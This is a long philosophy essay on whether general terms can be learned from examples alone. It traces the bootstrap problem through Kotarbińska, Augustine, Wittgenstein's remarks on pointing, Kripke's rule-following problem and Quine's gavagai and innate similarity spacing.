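# The bootstrap problem in ostensive definition: can general terms be learned from examples alone?

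## What ostensive definition is and why it raises a bootstrap problem

To define a word ostensively is to explain it by showing examples of what it applies to, without describing them in other words. Parents do this with small children, and language teachers do it with students whose language they do not speak. Nearly everyone uses it for colours, smells and tastes, since a description of sepia is of little use to someone who has never seen it. The method mostly works well for people who already speak a language. But a learner who must get their first words from examples seems to need other words, or something much like them, to see what the examples are examples of.

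A woman points at a ripe tomato and says "red" to someone who has never heard the word. She means the colour, but her pointing does not settle that, because nobody can point at a tomato's colour without pointing at the tomato. The tomato is also round, shiny, ripe and a fruit, and "red" could even be the name of that particular tomato, like a pet's name. If she then points at a red bus and says "red" again, she rules out roundness, ripeness, fruit and the pet name, but not shininess, because the bus is shiny too. She can rule that out by pointing at a shiny green apple, shaking her head and saying "not red", but she could still mean "red or orange" or "either a tomato or a bus".

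A general term such as "red" applies to many things, whereas a name belongs to one individual, so names are easier to define ostensively. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a speaker names a dog Freddie when the conversation has already made that dog stand out among several. Once the hearer knows which dog is meant, they don't have to work out what else the word applies to. In another example, a speaker looks at a bush and gives the name Charlie to "the insect on that branch". This works even if the branch holds many insects, provided that the speaker can see only one of them. But the speaker picked Charlie out using two general terms that were already in the language, "insect" and "branch".

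In the study of learning, the tomato together with the word "red" is called a positive labelled example, and the apple is a negative one. Each thing the woman could have meant is a hypothesis, a rule that determines whether the word applies to any given object. The hypotheses a learner can entertain make up that learner's hypothesis class. When several of them fit all the examples so far, the examples give no reason to prefer one. Whatever does make the learner prefer one is the learner's inductive bias. The term does not imply unfairness or error, since a learner who correctly guesses "colour" at once also has an inductive bias.

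### The missing respect

The Polish logician Janina Kotarbińska worked out the logical form of such definitions in *On Ostensive Definitions* (1959). In a slightly simplified wording it is this:

*x* is *F* if and only if *x* resembles the positive examples, and does not resemble the negative ones, in respect *R* and to degree *D*.

For "red", *R* is colour, and *D* is how close in colour a thing must come to the tomato and the bus. The teacher supplies the word and the examples, but not *R* or *D*. Kotarbińska concluded that the teacher has therefore offered a formula with two blanks, which logicians call a sentential function, rather than a statement. Like "*y* is taller than Anna", the formula is neither true nor false until someone fills in the blanks, and here the hearer has to do that. The teacher does commit herself to the weaker claim that some respect and some degree make the formula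 true. Kotarbińska called this the definitional assumption, and she thought it explained why people who give an ostensive definition feel that they are asserting something.

The assumption does not help the hearer much, because the hearer needs to know which *R* the teacher has in mind. If any feature can count as a respect, even "being either a tomato or a bus", then some *R* will fit whatever she points at, as long as she does not contradict herself.

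*D* is the easier of the two blanks to fill, because degrees of similarity are ordered. Kotarbińska relied on the principle that if a greater similarity is not enough for the word to apply, a lesser one is not enough either. Someone who learns that a tangerine is not close enough in colour to be red can therefore rule out lemons, which are further from red, without seeing one. But this only works if the learner is already comparing colours. Respects are not ordered in this way, so a learner who finds out that shape does not matter still cannot infer whether ripeness does.

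Teachers can still narrow *R* down. In one of Kotarbińska's examples, the teacher adds "Smell it", and the learner can then ignore every quality except smell. "Touch it" rules out far less, because people can feel temperature, consistency, shape and surface. The learner has to eliminate the irrelevant qualities by induction, comparing one case with another. Spoken instructions are useless to a learner who does not understand them, but the teacher could hold the thing under the learner's nose and sniff, which seems to narrow *R* without words.

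With an adult, the obvious course is to state *R* by saying "this colour is red". But the adult must already have learned "colour", either through a definition in other words or from examples of colours, which have many other things in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell held that anyone who traces verbal definitions back far enough reaches terms that have only ostensive definitions. C. H. Whiteley took it as a premise that people learn most of their elementary expressions by ostension.

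The bootstrap problem follows from combining Russell's view with Kotarbińska's form. Definitions in words ultimately rest on words that people learned from examples. To learn a general term from examples, a learner must know *R*, for instance that colour is what counts. But anyone who knows *R* already has a general term. So nobody can learn a first general term from examples, and if all the others rest on the first ones, nobody can learn any. Since people do learn to talk, at least one of these steps is false. Finding the false step is much the same as finding out who or what supplies *R*.

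Russell's step is the one that philosophers have attacked most openly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing in the logic of ostensive definitions supports his picture of a language built up from them. Ostensive definitions can add something new to a language. Before anyone named the insect Charlie, perhaps no combination of words could single it out. But a new term need not be among the first, and the speaker who named Charlie already had a whole language to work with. Giving up Russell's step blocks the conclusion that nobody can learn any general term, but it leaves the first general terms unexplained.

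### Augustine's two accounts

A famous early answer comes from the North African theologian Augustine, in *Confessions*, written around the year 400. He claims to remember learning to speak. His elders named a thing and pointed to it, and he understood that the name belonged to the thing. They did not drill him in words, as they later did in letters. Faces, glances, gestures and tones of voice helped him understand. Augustine calls these a "natural language, common to all nations", from which a child can tell whether the speaker wants a thing or wants to avoid it. He also heard the same words repeatedly in different phrases, and only gradually worked out which objects they stood for.

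All this is a good deal more than a bare pointing finger. A child who watches a hungry adult reach for a tomato has some reason to connect the adult's word with the food and not with the table under it. The reaching fits "tomato", "food", "ripe" and "mine" about equally well, though, and if the adult's word happens to be "red" it may mislead. Augustine's child is also well equipped from the start. Before he has any words he has wishes that he is trying to get across, and he takes it for granted that the grown-ups mean something by their noises. Augustine credits this to the mind that God gave him, which is an acknowledgement that the examples had help. (Ludwig Wittgenstein later made the passage his target, arguing that pointing presupposes a place for the word.)

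In *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher"), a dialogue between Augustine and his son Adeodatus, the two agree that people can point to bodies and to some of their qualities, and that actors and the deaf can convey still more by gesture. But a gesture, like a word, is itself a sign, so they ask whether a teacher could show the thing itself without a sign. Suppose someone asks what walking is, and the teacher, who is already walking, speeds up to demonstrate. The learner may well conclude that walking is hurrying. In *Augustine on Words, Signs, Thought, and Things in De Magistro*, Noone (2020) explains more generally that a learner will take any change in an activity already under way for the thing meant, so the teacher can only demonstrate what he is not already doing when asked.

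The difficulty remains even if the teacher stands still before starting to walk. Nawar (2015), in *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding*, points to a later passage in which Adeodatus asks why a learner who sees the teacher walk should not take walking to be strolling, or going exactly as far as the teacher went. He concludes that nobody can teach anything without signs.

Augustine replies with the example of a man who knows nothing about bird-catching but comes to understand what it is by watching a bird-catcher, without any explanation. Adeodatus objects that the man has seen only part of bird-catching, and so is no better off than the person watching someone walk. Augustine answers that if the man is intelligent enough, he will recognise the whole craft from the part he has seen. Adeodatus accepts this and now grants that an intelligent observer could learn what walking is from a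 few steps.

It probably should not have satisfied him. Nawar observes that neither speaker explains how being intelligent resolves the difficulty. "Intelligent" here names whatever in the observer supplies *R*. The example has some force, since people evidently do sometimes get from a few instances to the general case without anyone giving them a sign. But the observer is a grown man who presumably knows what birds are and why somebody would want to catch one, so his success is no evidence about a learner who has no general terms yet.

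On Noone's account of the end of the dialogue, Augustine thought that the senses acquaint people with bodies directly, while to understand things that only the mind can grasp, each person consults an inner Teacher, who is Christ. This Teacher could supply *R*, but Augustine invokes him for intelligible things. He leaves walking, which anyone can see, to the observer's eyes and intelligence, and does not explain how these supply *R*.

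### What "prior general term" can mean

Many commentators have read the walking and bird-catching passages as an early version of Wittgenstein's point about the ambiguity of pointing. Nawar thinks this is slightly misleading, because in these scenes nobody points or says a word for the observer to interpret. Adeodatus is asking how an observer learns what walking is, rather than what the word "walking" means. In Nawar's sense, having a concept of walking means being able to apply it when appropriate, tell walking from other things and think of particular cases as cases of walking, whereas someone who understands the word knows that it stands for walking.

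On this reading, Augustine thinks a person must have a concept before he can learn the word for it. His example is *sarabarae*, a puzzling word in the Book of Daniel. If someone tells him that it means certain head-coverings, he understands only because he has already seen heads and coverings. He says that even the word "head" was just a noise to him as a small child until, after hearing it many times, he noticed that people used it for something he already knew well by sight. At most, he thinks, words direct a person to look in the right place.

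Nawar's distinction bears on the step in the bootstrap argument where knowing *R* amounts to having a general term. "General term" could mean at least three things there, and whether anyone can learn general terms from examples alone depends on which meaning is used.

It could stand for a word that the learner already understands, such as "colour". The step is then too strong, because every speaker once had no words. If first words come from examples at all, something other than a word has to supply *R*. A philosopher who insists that it must be a word needs another explanation of how infants begin. Read this way, the argument gives no good reason to deny that examples can teach a first word.

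*R* could also stand for a concept for which the learner has no word. A child who can already think of things as alike in colour does not have to get that idea from tomatoes and buses, and only needs to connect "red" with part of it. Examples could then teach first words, but the child presumably has concepts of shape and food as well, and must still work out which one the teacher means. The concept also has to come from somewhere. Adeodatus's puzzle about how a few steps can reveal the whole of walking concerns this earlier problem, which arises before any word is involved. If concepts are also learned from examples, the learner needs another *R* to learn them, and the bootstrap problem returns. If they are not, then the examples taught the child a word, but the general idea came from something else.

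Or it could stand for much less, a disposition to react in the same way to some things and differently to others, with no thought of what they have in common. A bird that eats red berries and leaves the green ones has such a disposition, which may be innate. Kotarbińska allowed for something similar. She stretched the word "induction" to cover a learner who starts from perception, without stated premises, and reaches no stated conclusion, but who from then on behaves "as if he based himself on a general statement". She conceded that this was vague, but said she would rather risk the vagueness than keep silent about something essential. The vagueness matters because nearly any regular behaviour, even a thermostat's, is "as if" based on a general statement. It is far from obvious that a learner who merely sorts things correctly has a general term at all.

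But every learner needs at least a disposition to treat some things as more alike than others. Someone no more inclined to group the tomato with the next red or round thing than with anything else could not apply the word to new cases. In this weakest sense, examples alone are never enough, and the remaining disagreement is over how much the learner must bring to them and where that comes from.

Supervised machine learning raises the same question. Engineers give a program labelled examples, such as photographs with and without the label "tomato", and adjust it until its answers match the labels. Many different rules would match the labels equally well, so something else has to determine which rule the program will apply to the next photograph.

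## Wittgenstein's argument that pointing presupposes a place for the word

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, starts from Augustine's memory of learning to speak. He thinks Augustine's account fits words like "table" and "bread", and people's names, but leaves other kinds of word unexplained. In many of the book's numbered remarks, Wittgenstein argues with an imagined opponent. The remarks most directly about pointing are §6 and §§26–36.

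In §26 Wittgenstein grants that naming a thing is like attaching a label to it, and that this prepares people to use the word. But he asks what exactly it prepares them for. People shout single words like "Water!" and "Help!" for quite different purposes, and attaching a label to a thing doesn't show anyone how to use the word.

### Two nuts and a chess king

In §28 someone points at two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." Wittgenstein regards this definition as "perfectly exact". Yet a hearer who does not know what sort of word "two" is may take it as a name for this particular pair of nuts. Conversely, if the speaker is naming the pair, the hearer may take the name for a number. When someone points to a person and says their name, a hearer might even take it for the name of a colour, a race or a point of the compass.

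These mistakes are more basic than mistaking "red" for "shiny", because the hearer has the wrong idea of how the word is used. *Peters and Initiation/ Williams and the ‘courtesy’ of elders* (2016), a set of lecture notes from the University of Warwick, gives the example of someone who points towards a man and says "This is N". If N is the man, it makes sense to say that N is taller than Sally, but it is odd to say that N is darker than Andy's hair. If N is the colour of the man's hair, the reverse is true. Someone who knows what sort of thing "N" stands for therefore already knows a good deal about how to use the word.

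The obvious fix is to say "This number is called 'two'". Wittgenstein agrees in §29 that the word "number" shows the hearer where in the language the new word belongs, and that such additions sometimes prevent misunderstanding. But the hearer must understand "number", which people can also take in different ways. If the teacher defines it with other words, the hearer must understand those too, and so on to the last definition in the chain. Wittgenstein compares the reply that there is no last definition to denying that a road has a last house because somebody could always build another.

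Wittgenstein concludes in §30 that an ostensive definition explains a word when the word's overall role in the language is already clear. Someone who knows that "sepia" is a colour-word can learn its meaning from a sample. More generally, a person must already know or be able to do something before he can ask what a thing is called.

In §31 Wittgenstein uses chess to try to work out what a learner must already know or be able to do. Showing someone a piece and saying "This is the king" tells him how to use it if he knows all the rules and just hasn't seen the piece before. The same words can also help a player who learned chess by watching, after simpler board games, and who never learned or formulated a rule. For example, the pieces in this set may be unfamiliar to him. Even a beginner can learn from "This is the king; it can move like this", provided that he has played other games, or watched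 them with understanding, and so knows what a piece in a game is. Without some such background, he sees a carved piece of wood and hears a noise but doesn't learn what the king is.

Wittgenstein applies this argument to Augustine in §32. He thinks Augustine describes the child as if it had arrived in a strange country already speaking a language, but not the local one. Travellers do learn words from what the inhabitants point at. They often have to guess, but they can wonder in their own language whether a word means a fruit or its colour. Wittgenstein says that Augustine's child can likewise already think but not yet speak, where "think" means something like "talk to itself". Augustine could fairly object to this account of thinking. He held that a person can know a thing well by sight before learning any word for it, and this need not involve silent speech.

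### Pointing to the colour

The opponent in §33 thinks that a learner needs no language, only to know or guess whether the teacher is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. If this is right, the teacher's attention fills in the missing respect *R* in Kotarbińska's formula, and the learner only has to detect it.

Wittgenstein replies by asking the reader to point to a piece of paper, and then to its shape, its colour and its number. The finger may do the same thing each time, but the reader will say that he meant something different by each gesture, because he concentrated on the colour or on the shape. Wittgenstein asks how he did that, and lists cases. People attend to a colour when they compare two blues, mix paint to match the sky, or fetch a blue book. Sometimes they hold up a hand to hide a thing's outline, or stare and try to remember where they saw the colour before. To attend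 to a shape, they may trace it or screw up their eyes to blur the colour, but none of the things on the list happens every time.

In §34 Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who always follows the outline with his eyes, and always has the same feeling as he does it, when he attends to a shape. The teacher points to a round object and says, "That is called a 'circle'." The hearer sees the teacher's eyes move and even has the same feeling, but he can still use the word for something else, perhaps only for circles of that size. What he points to when someone later asks him for a circle shows how he took the definition. Wittgenstein adds in §35 that whether the teacher had pointed to the shape would still depend on what happened before and after. In the same way, pushing a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only if people are playing chess. In §36 he suspects that people assume pointing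 to the shape must be a mental action because they cannot find one bodily action that it consists of.

This is a good argument against the idea that a private act fixes what a word means, but a much weaker one for the claim that attention does not help. When a teacher covers the outline of a vase with her hand, it is more likely that she means the color blue, and Wittgenstein does not suggest otherwise in these remarks.

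### The regress, step by step

Wittgenstein never set out his argument in numbered steps, but one can build a regress from these remarks, that is, a chain in which meeting each requirement creates another:

1. Any ostensive definition can be taken in more than one way (§28).
2. So a learner gets the right meaning from one only if the role of the new word is already clear to them (§30).
3. The role is clear only to a learner who already understands a word for it, such as "number" or "colour" (§29).
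4. People learn every word through a definition, either ostensive or in other words.
5. A definition in other words helps only a learner who already understands those words.

Premise 4 implies that a person learned their first word from a definition. Premises 2, 3 and 5 imply that they needed an earlier word to understand that definition, and by the same reasoning another before that, without end. At least one premise must therefore be false, as with the bootstrap problem.

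Premise 2 does not strictly follow from premise 1, because a hearer who *can* misunderstand a definition may still understand it. Wittgenstein says that the man shown the nuts perhaps does not misunderstand. One could therefore deny premise 2 and hold that first words are lucky guesses, but luck does not explain well how children learn thousands of words, mostly in the same way as their neighbours. Whatever makes the right guess come naturally to them would explain what premise 2 uses the word's role to explain.

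The opponent in §33 accepts premise 2 but denies premise 3, since he thinks attention can make the role clear without a word. Wittgenstein rejects this account of attention, but he does not accept premise 3 either. In §29 he says that whether the definition must include the word "number" depends on the circumstances and on the person. In §30 he allows that what a learner needs may be an ability. The chess player who learned by watching understands "This is the king" without knowing any stated rules, because he is "master of a game" in another sense.

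So these remarks support the claim that an ostensive definition works only for someone who can already take part in an activity where the new word has a use. They do not show the stronger claim that a learner needs earlier words. Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, reads them in much the same way. On that reading, naming presupposes too much ability with language to be the foundation of language, which is instead something like custom, or training in certain activities.

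Abilities can be nearly as demanding as words, however. To know what a piece in a game is, a person must have some idea of taking turns, of forbidden moves, and of one object standing for a role that another could fill. This looks a lot like having a concept. An infant who has never heard a word may have nothing comparable. If so, it cannot learn its first word from an ostensive definition, even if premise 3 is false. Wittgenstein accepts this result and avoids the problem by denying premise 4.

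### Training before definition

In §2 Wittgenstein imagines a builder with an assistant and a language of four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word and the assistant brings the right stone. In §6 this is the whole language of a tribe. To teach it to the children, an adult points to a slab, directs a child's attention to it and says "slab". Wittgenstein calls this "ostensive teaching" rather than ostensive definition, because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called. People learn to do that later (§27). He regards ostensive teaching as part of training children to perform certain actions, use words as they do so and react to the words of others.

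The training may link the word with a mental picture of a slab, but the builder shouts "Slab!" to get a slab, not to give his assistant a picture. The assistant understands him if he brings a slab. Wittgenstein points out that with different training, the same pointing and the same word would have produced a quite different understanding. He compares this to connecting a rod and a lever, which sets up a brake only if the rest of the mechanism is there.

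This could supply *R*. The stones differ in colour, weight and dirtiness as well as in shape, but only shape matters to the job. If a child brings a grey pillar because the slab was grey, the builder sends it back. The child can learn to ignore colour this way without a word for colour or shape, and without any explanation.

The child must also react in the right way. It must look at the stone, not at the adult's finger, and a correction must make it less likely to fetch pillars in general, not just that pillar or pillars on that morning. On Simpson's reading in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting* (2013), the background that makes naming possible comes partly from the practice of the child's elders and partly from the child's natural reactions, which the elders nudge and redirect until the child reacts as they do. He quotes a later remark in which Wittgenstein describes such teaching: "I do it,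 he does it after me". The teacher encourages the pupil, holds him back or lets him go on, and does not explain any word by means of itself.

Commentators disagree about how much training can explain. Valeri (2025), in *‘Bring Me an Apple!’*, reads Wittgenstein as saying that people learn customs through training, much as animals do, but she adds that training alone is not a full account. One dispute concerns Wittgenstein's German word *Abrichtung*, which suggests the training of animals. *Wittgenstein’s Relevance to Philosophy of Education* rejects the animal reading for one in which learners gradually gain mastery and independence. According to Christopher Joseph An, the philosopher Michael Luntley holds that §6 relies on a capacity to attend, which a child can have before it has any concepts.

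The few assumptions that make Luntley's proposal attractive may not be enough. Attention without concepts could lead the child to notice the slab, but the slab is both grey and flat, and noticing it does not single out either property. To pick out the flatness, the child has to attend to the slab in a particular respect, and Wittgenstein discusses in §§33–36 how hard it is to say what that consists in.

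### Williams: the teacher already knows

According to Meredith Williams, by contrast, the people around the novice have the structure that the novice lacks. In *Blind Obedience*, she argues that Wittgenstein's basic problem is "normative similarity", or which things count as the same when it is possible to get this wrong. She thinks readers must distinguish the master of a practice from the novice to understand Wittgenstein on this.

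Williams's earlier paper, *The Significance of Learning in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (1994), gives her account of how the novice becomes a master. According to the Warwick lecturer, she thinks that only someone who already grasps correct and incorrect patterns of use can follow an ostensive definition. Training requires only that the pupil respond to conditioning, as many animals do. This leaves her with a bootstrap problem of her own, because it is unclear how any amount of conditioning gets the pupil to use words correctly or incorrectly, rather than just regularly.

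Williams's solution is that competent speakers treat the novice's noises as judgments and requests before they fully are. In a passage that Simpson quotes, she says that the learner speaks and makes requests only "by virtue of a courtesy extended to the learner". When a toddler lifts her arms and says "up", her father takes this as a request and picks her up. If she says "up" when she wants to be put down, he says "No, *down*". He already knows what the word is for, so its role is clear to somebody, as premise 2 demands, though not to the learner. Williams can say that premise 2 is true of definitions, and that premise 4 is false because first words come from training.

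The University of Warwick lecturer objects by asking what makes a pupil apt to respond to being treated as a speaker, since only some creatures do. Plenty of people talk to their cats and treat the miaows as requests, but the cats don't converse. The difference between a child and a cat must lie in the creatures themselves, so being treated as a speaker is not enough to make a creature one.

This objection seems right against the strong claim that novices have the abilities of speakers because others credit them with those abilities. It does not refute the more modest claim that the teacher's knowledge of *R* shapes which responses the learner keeps. But even if that claim is true, the father only gives the child more examples when he rejects one use of "up" and accepts another. To extend the word to the next case, she still needs a disposition of her own to find the right cases alike.

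Others have rejected the social account more broadly. In *Wittgenstein and the path of learning*, Luntley defends an individualistic reading against Williams and Simpson. *Wittgenstein, Social Views and Intransitive Learning* argues that Williams's account fails along with two similar ones, and that learning is usually social only in the fairly trivial sense that there are public criteria for whether someone has learned something. Wittgenstein may not have meant to explain how training succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his criticism of the idea that language rests on ostensive definitions was decisive, but his positive views about such definitions "remain elusive".

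### Engelland: seeing what people mean

In *Ostension* (2014), Chad Engelland thinks that Augustine was closer to the truth. He distinguishes ostension from ostensive definition. According to Clavel Vázquez (*C. Engelland, Ostension*, 2017), Engelland's ostension is a bodily movement that makes something jointly present to the person moving and an onlooker, and it need not be meant to communicate. A mother who reaches for a cup and says "cup" to her husband isn't defining the word, but she shows a watching infant what she is concerned with, and the infant can learn the word by eavesdropping.

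Engelland's central claim is that the infant perceives an adult's intention in her movement, rather than inferring a hidden mental state from it. Such an inference, he argues, would require prior experience of hidden mental states, which behaviour alone could not provide. His view therefore differs from that of the opponent in §33, who put the answer in an inner act of concentration. Engelland denies premise 3, because a visible intention can make the role clear without a word. He also denies premise 4, because the infant gets no definition at all.

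Even if Engelland is right that people can see intentions, the mother's reach still fits "cup", "drink" and "blue" equally well, like the hungry adult's reach for the tomato. The hearer in §34 could also see the teacher's eyes follow the outline and still take "circle" differently. Engelland acknowledges that an infant's situation is extremely ambiguous, but says that natural wants, daily routines and games, and the repetition of a word in different contexts reduce the ambiguity. For example, a word that comes up at breakfast, in the bath and at the shops is less likely to mean "breakfast". To resolve the remaining ambiguity, he relies on a common human nature, which inclines people to divide the world into individual things and kinds in a shared way.

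The philosopher David Macarthur, in an admiring review of *Ostension*, doubts that this appeal to natural inclinations does more than qualify the ambiguity problem. A finger pointed at a pine tree could indicate the tree, the wood, the needles, the colour or the number one. He also wonders whether the solution is worth accepting a theory of human essence taken from Aristotle. Clavel Vázquez is mostly sympathetic, and her main criticism concerns how Engelland separates philosophy from science.

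Macarthur also complains that Engelland sets up a false choice. Engelland attributes to Wittgenstein the view that children learn words only when somebody teaches them, and Bowler (2017), in *Ostension*, reports the same charge. But §6 describes one way of training children, and Wittgenstein could consistently allow that they overhear a great deal as well. Macarthur thinks Wittgenstein was examining what it is for a word to have meaning, not proposing a theory of child development, and would have distrusted the question of how children learn their first words one at a time.

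The two also disagree about Engelland's son, who picked up the word "milk" by himself and then used it for every liquid, including water and urine. Engelland says that the boy rightly understood that his parents were speaking of a liquid, and that children rarely need correction. Macarthur replies that a child who calls urine "milk" doesn't know what "milk" means and needs someone to correct him. Macarthur is right that the boy doesn't know what the word means, but the boy might also learn this without correction, by hearing people call other liquids "water" and "juice". A shared nature and a visible intention seem to have been enough for him to connect the word with liquids, but not with milk in particular.

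### Kripke's problem

Williams and Engelland both try to explain how a learner arrives at the right rule. The American philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein a doubt about whether anything makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another. Suppose that a pupil has written the natural numbers from 1 to 100 without a mistake, and her teacher says that she has learned to add one each time. Her answers fit equally well with a rule of adding one up to 100 and two after that. Similarly, someone who has correctly sorted everything she has ever seen into red and not red may be following a rule that would lead her to classify the next tomato differently from everyone else.

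So far this is underdetermination, and more answers would narrow it down. Kripke's problem remains even if one could look into the pupil's mind. In *Wittgenstein, McDowell and Therapeutic Philosophy*, Barber (2003) summarises the argument that people can interpret the rules for their words in infinitely many ways, and that no fact about a speaker's past mental history settles which one she meant. The pupil may have thought "add one" at every step, but that leaves open what she meant by "add". Wittgenstein makes a related point about someone who pictures a cube on hearing the word "cube". That picture fits a triangular prism under a suitable method of projection. If the person also has the method in mind, perhaps as a diagram, she can apply the diagram in more than one way.

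Simpson thinks that Kripke was wrong to read this as scepticism. The sceptic assumes that understanding always rests on an interpretation, then finds that any interpretation can be challenged by another. Simpson reads Wittgenstein as trying to get rid of that assumption. People ordinarily apply words without hesitating or interpreting anything, and they can do so together because they have had similar training and react in similar ways. This describes successful rule-following, but a reader may reasonably feel that Simpson has declined to say what makes the pupil's 101 correct, apart from the fact that everyone trained as she was would write it too.

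Either way, the rule-following problem counts against solving the bootstrap problem with a prior word. A learner who is given the word "colour" before she is shown the tomato can use it only if she already applies it as her teacher does. Wittgenstein asks in §29 whether there is only one way of taking that word. If there are several, the earlier general term leaves her needing *R* again, and at some point she must go on to the next case without a further word to guide her.

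## Whether innate similarity or natural kinds can replace prior terms

A learner with no earlier words to guide her from her examples to the next case needs some other guide. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine thought that people start life finding some things more alike than others, so nobody has to tell a child that a tomato and a bus match in colour. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam looked outside the learner. They held that "water" applies to whatever shares the inner nature of the samples people first called "water", even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Either proposal would supply Kotarbińska's missing respect *R* without an earlier word. But Quine also described a case in which examples seem unable to settle what a word applies to, however good the learner's sense of similarity.

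### Gavagai

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Listening for more remarks won't get her far, because people make them one at a time. Suppose the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". If a man says the one for "Rabbit" when a white rabbit passes, she can't tell whether he would also have agreed to the other two. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether he assents or dissents. She must also guess which of his noises means "yes". Quine suggests that she repeat the man's own remarks back to him and see what he usually answers.

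These questions rule out many wrong guesses. If "gavagai" meant "white", the man would assent when he saw a white chicken and dissent when he saw a brown rabbit. Suppose the linguist finds that the man assents in exactly the situations where an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?". "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" then have the same *stimulus meaning*, Quine's term for the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to a sentence and those that would prompt him to dissent.

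The word may still not apply to rabbits. It could apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as the ear of a living rabbit, or to rabbit stages, which are brief stretches of a rabbit's life. It could also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so the man would assent on the same occasions whichever of these he was talking about. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it. This difficulty is worse than the one with the tomato, because a learner who thinks that "red" means "shiny" will eventually see something red and dull, but no scene contains a rabbit without rabbit parts.

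The linguist could point to the rabbit's ears, then to its tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the man says yes, "gavagai" does not seem to apply to parts, since ears and a tail are different parts. But she can ask this only if she knows which of his expressions means "the same as". If the one she used means "belongs to the same rabbit as", he would say yes even if "gavagai" did apply to parts. Quine argues that she could make any of the rival translations fit everything the man says by adjusting her translations of "same", "another", the plural and similar devices together.

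So far, the linguist's evidence underdetermines her translation, just as a detective's clues can fit two suspects equally well even though one of them is guilty. Quine goes further and claims that translation is *indeterminate*. Even someone who knew everything the man was disposed to say in every possible situation could not discover whether he was talking about rabbits or rabbit parts, because there is no further fact to discover. Philosophers call indeterminacy about what a word applies to "indeterminacy of reference".

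This does not follow from underdetermination alone. Quine also assumes that because people learn language from publicly observable cues, meaning cannot consist in anything beyond their dispositions to respond to such cues. A philosopher who thinks that meaning depends partly on a speaker's brain, or on causal links between words and rabbits, can agree that the linguist lacks evidence but still hold that there is something for her to be right about. Quine would not have minded that his conclusion also sounds odd when applied to our own language. He says that a perverse and ingenious person could translate a fellow English speaker's remarks in a way that attributes bizarre beliefs to him but fits everything he is disposed to say.

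The bootstrap problem requires only underdetermination. Quine makes the stronger claim that there is no fact about whether adults are talking about rabbits or rabbit stages. If he is right, the child's task is a little easier, because she cannot be wrong about which they mean as long as she comes to talk as they do. But to talk as they do, she must learn more than when to say "rabbit".

### Why "apple" is harder than "red"

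Quine thinks that a child can learn "red" and "water" by ostension because she only has to learn how much of what is going on around her counts as red or as water. These words refer cumulatively, so water added to water is still water. To learn "apple", she must also learn how much counts as *an* apple, and where one apple stops and another begins. "Apple" is therefore a sortal, a general term whose meaning determines what counts as one thing of its kind. The difference lies in the words, since "shoe", "pair of shoes" and "footwear" all apply to the same stuff. The contents of a rack can be counted as six shoes or as three pairs of shoes, but "footwear" provides no unit for counting them.

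On Quine's account, an infant at first treats even "Mama" like "red" and "water", as a word for something that turns up from time to time rather than as the name of a person who goes away and comes back. The child greets all three alike: "Hello! more mama, more red, more water." The child could learn "apple" in this way too, as a word for apple stuff.

Using plurals doesn't prove that she has gone beyond this. A child who looks at a heap of apples and says "apples" may think the word means apple stuff in heaps, much as "warm water" means water that is warm. She may make the same mistake with "blocks" and "balls", and adults could easily miss it. Quine thinks they can find out what she means only by talking with her about "that apple", "the same apple" and "another apple".

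But "same" and "another" make little sense to a child who has no sortals to use them with. Quine answers that she learns these words and her first sortals together, gradually adjusting each. He compares her to a climber in a chimney, who stays up by pressing against both sides. This challenges the regress, which assumes that each word depends on one learned earlier. If a child learns a group of words together, the group may need no earlier word, even though each word in it needs the others.

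Quine is less clear about how the child begins. In an example he admits is unrealistic, she learns "same person" as a single expression from pairs of sightings. Her parents use it when she sees her mother twice, or her father twice, but not when she sees one and then the other. To learn "same" by itself, she would still have to notice what this expression shares with others like it.

In *The Roots of Reference* (1974), Quine gives a fuller account of such words. The many views of a dog called Fido resemble one another in one way, and those of another dog, Laika, resemble one another in a somewhat different way. To learn "dog", a child has to detect a similarity between these two patterns of similarity. A teacher who points while saying "this is a dog" must also keep pointing at the same dog. Quine thinks children can follow this because people are naturally "body-minded".

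A child who watches Fido run behind a tree and expects him to come out on the other side is already treating him as one thing, before she can say "same dog". If children do this, they can perceive what counts as one dog, and need "same" and "another" only to talk about it. Even without experimental results on infants, Quine's account seems to rely on an ability to pick out bodies that he had hoped to explain partly through language. That ability would also explain why a child is unlikely to take "rabbit" to mean a rabbit stage, although she still couldn't tell from it whether the word means "rabbit", "animal" or "pet".

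### The innate spacing of qualities

Quine argues that a child can learn even "red" from examples only if she already finds red things more like one another than like blue things. Otherwise, praising her for saying "red" in front of a dozen red things will not help her with the thirteenth.

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, credits people with "an innate flair" for natural kinds. Learning "yellow" from samples is a sort of induction, and it needs a standard of similarity that the learner did not get from the samples. According to the Wikipedia article *Natural kind*, his example is an animal that is rewarded for responding to a red circle and then responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine adds that without "some such prior spacing of qualities, we could never acquire a habit".

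Quine uses "spacing" because he thinks of qualities as lying at various distances from one another for a given learner. In *Word and Object* he describes how to estimate these distances. Adults encourage a child to say "red" when she sees crimson and discourage her when she sees yellow. If she then says it of pink but not of orange, crimson and pink must be closer together for her than crimson and orange. Her hesitations give further clues. None of this requires her to have a word for colour, or any idea of what the samples have in common.

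So if Quine is right, the bootstrap argument goes wrong in claiming that anyone who knows *R* already has a general term. The child behaves as if she knew *R*, but she has only a disposition to react to some things in the same way, which is the weakest of the three things that "general term" could mean in that argument.

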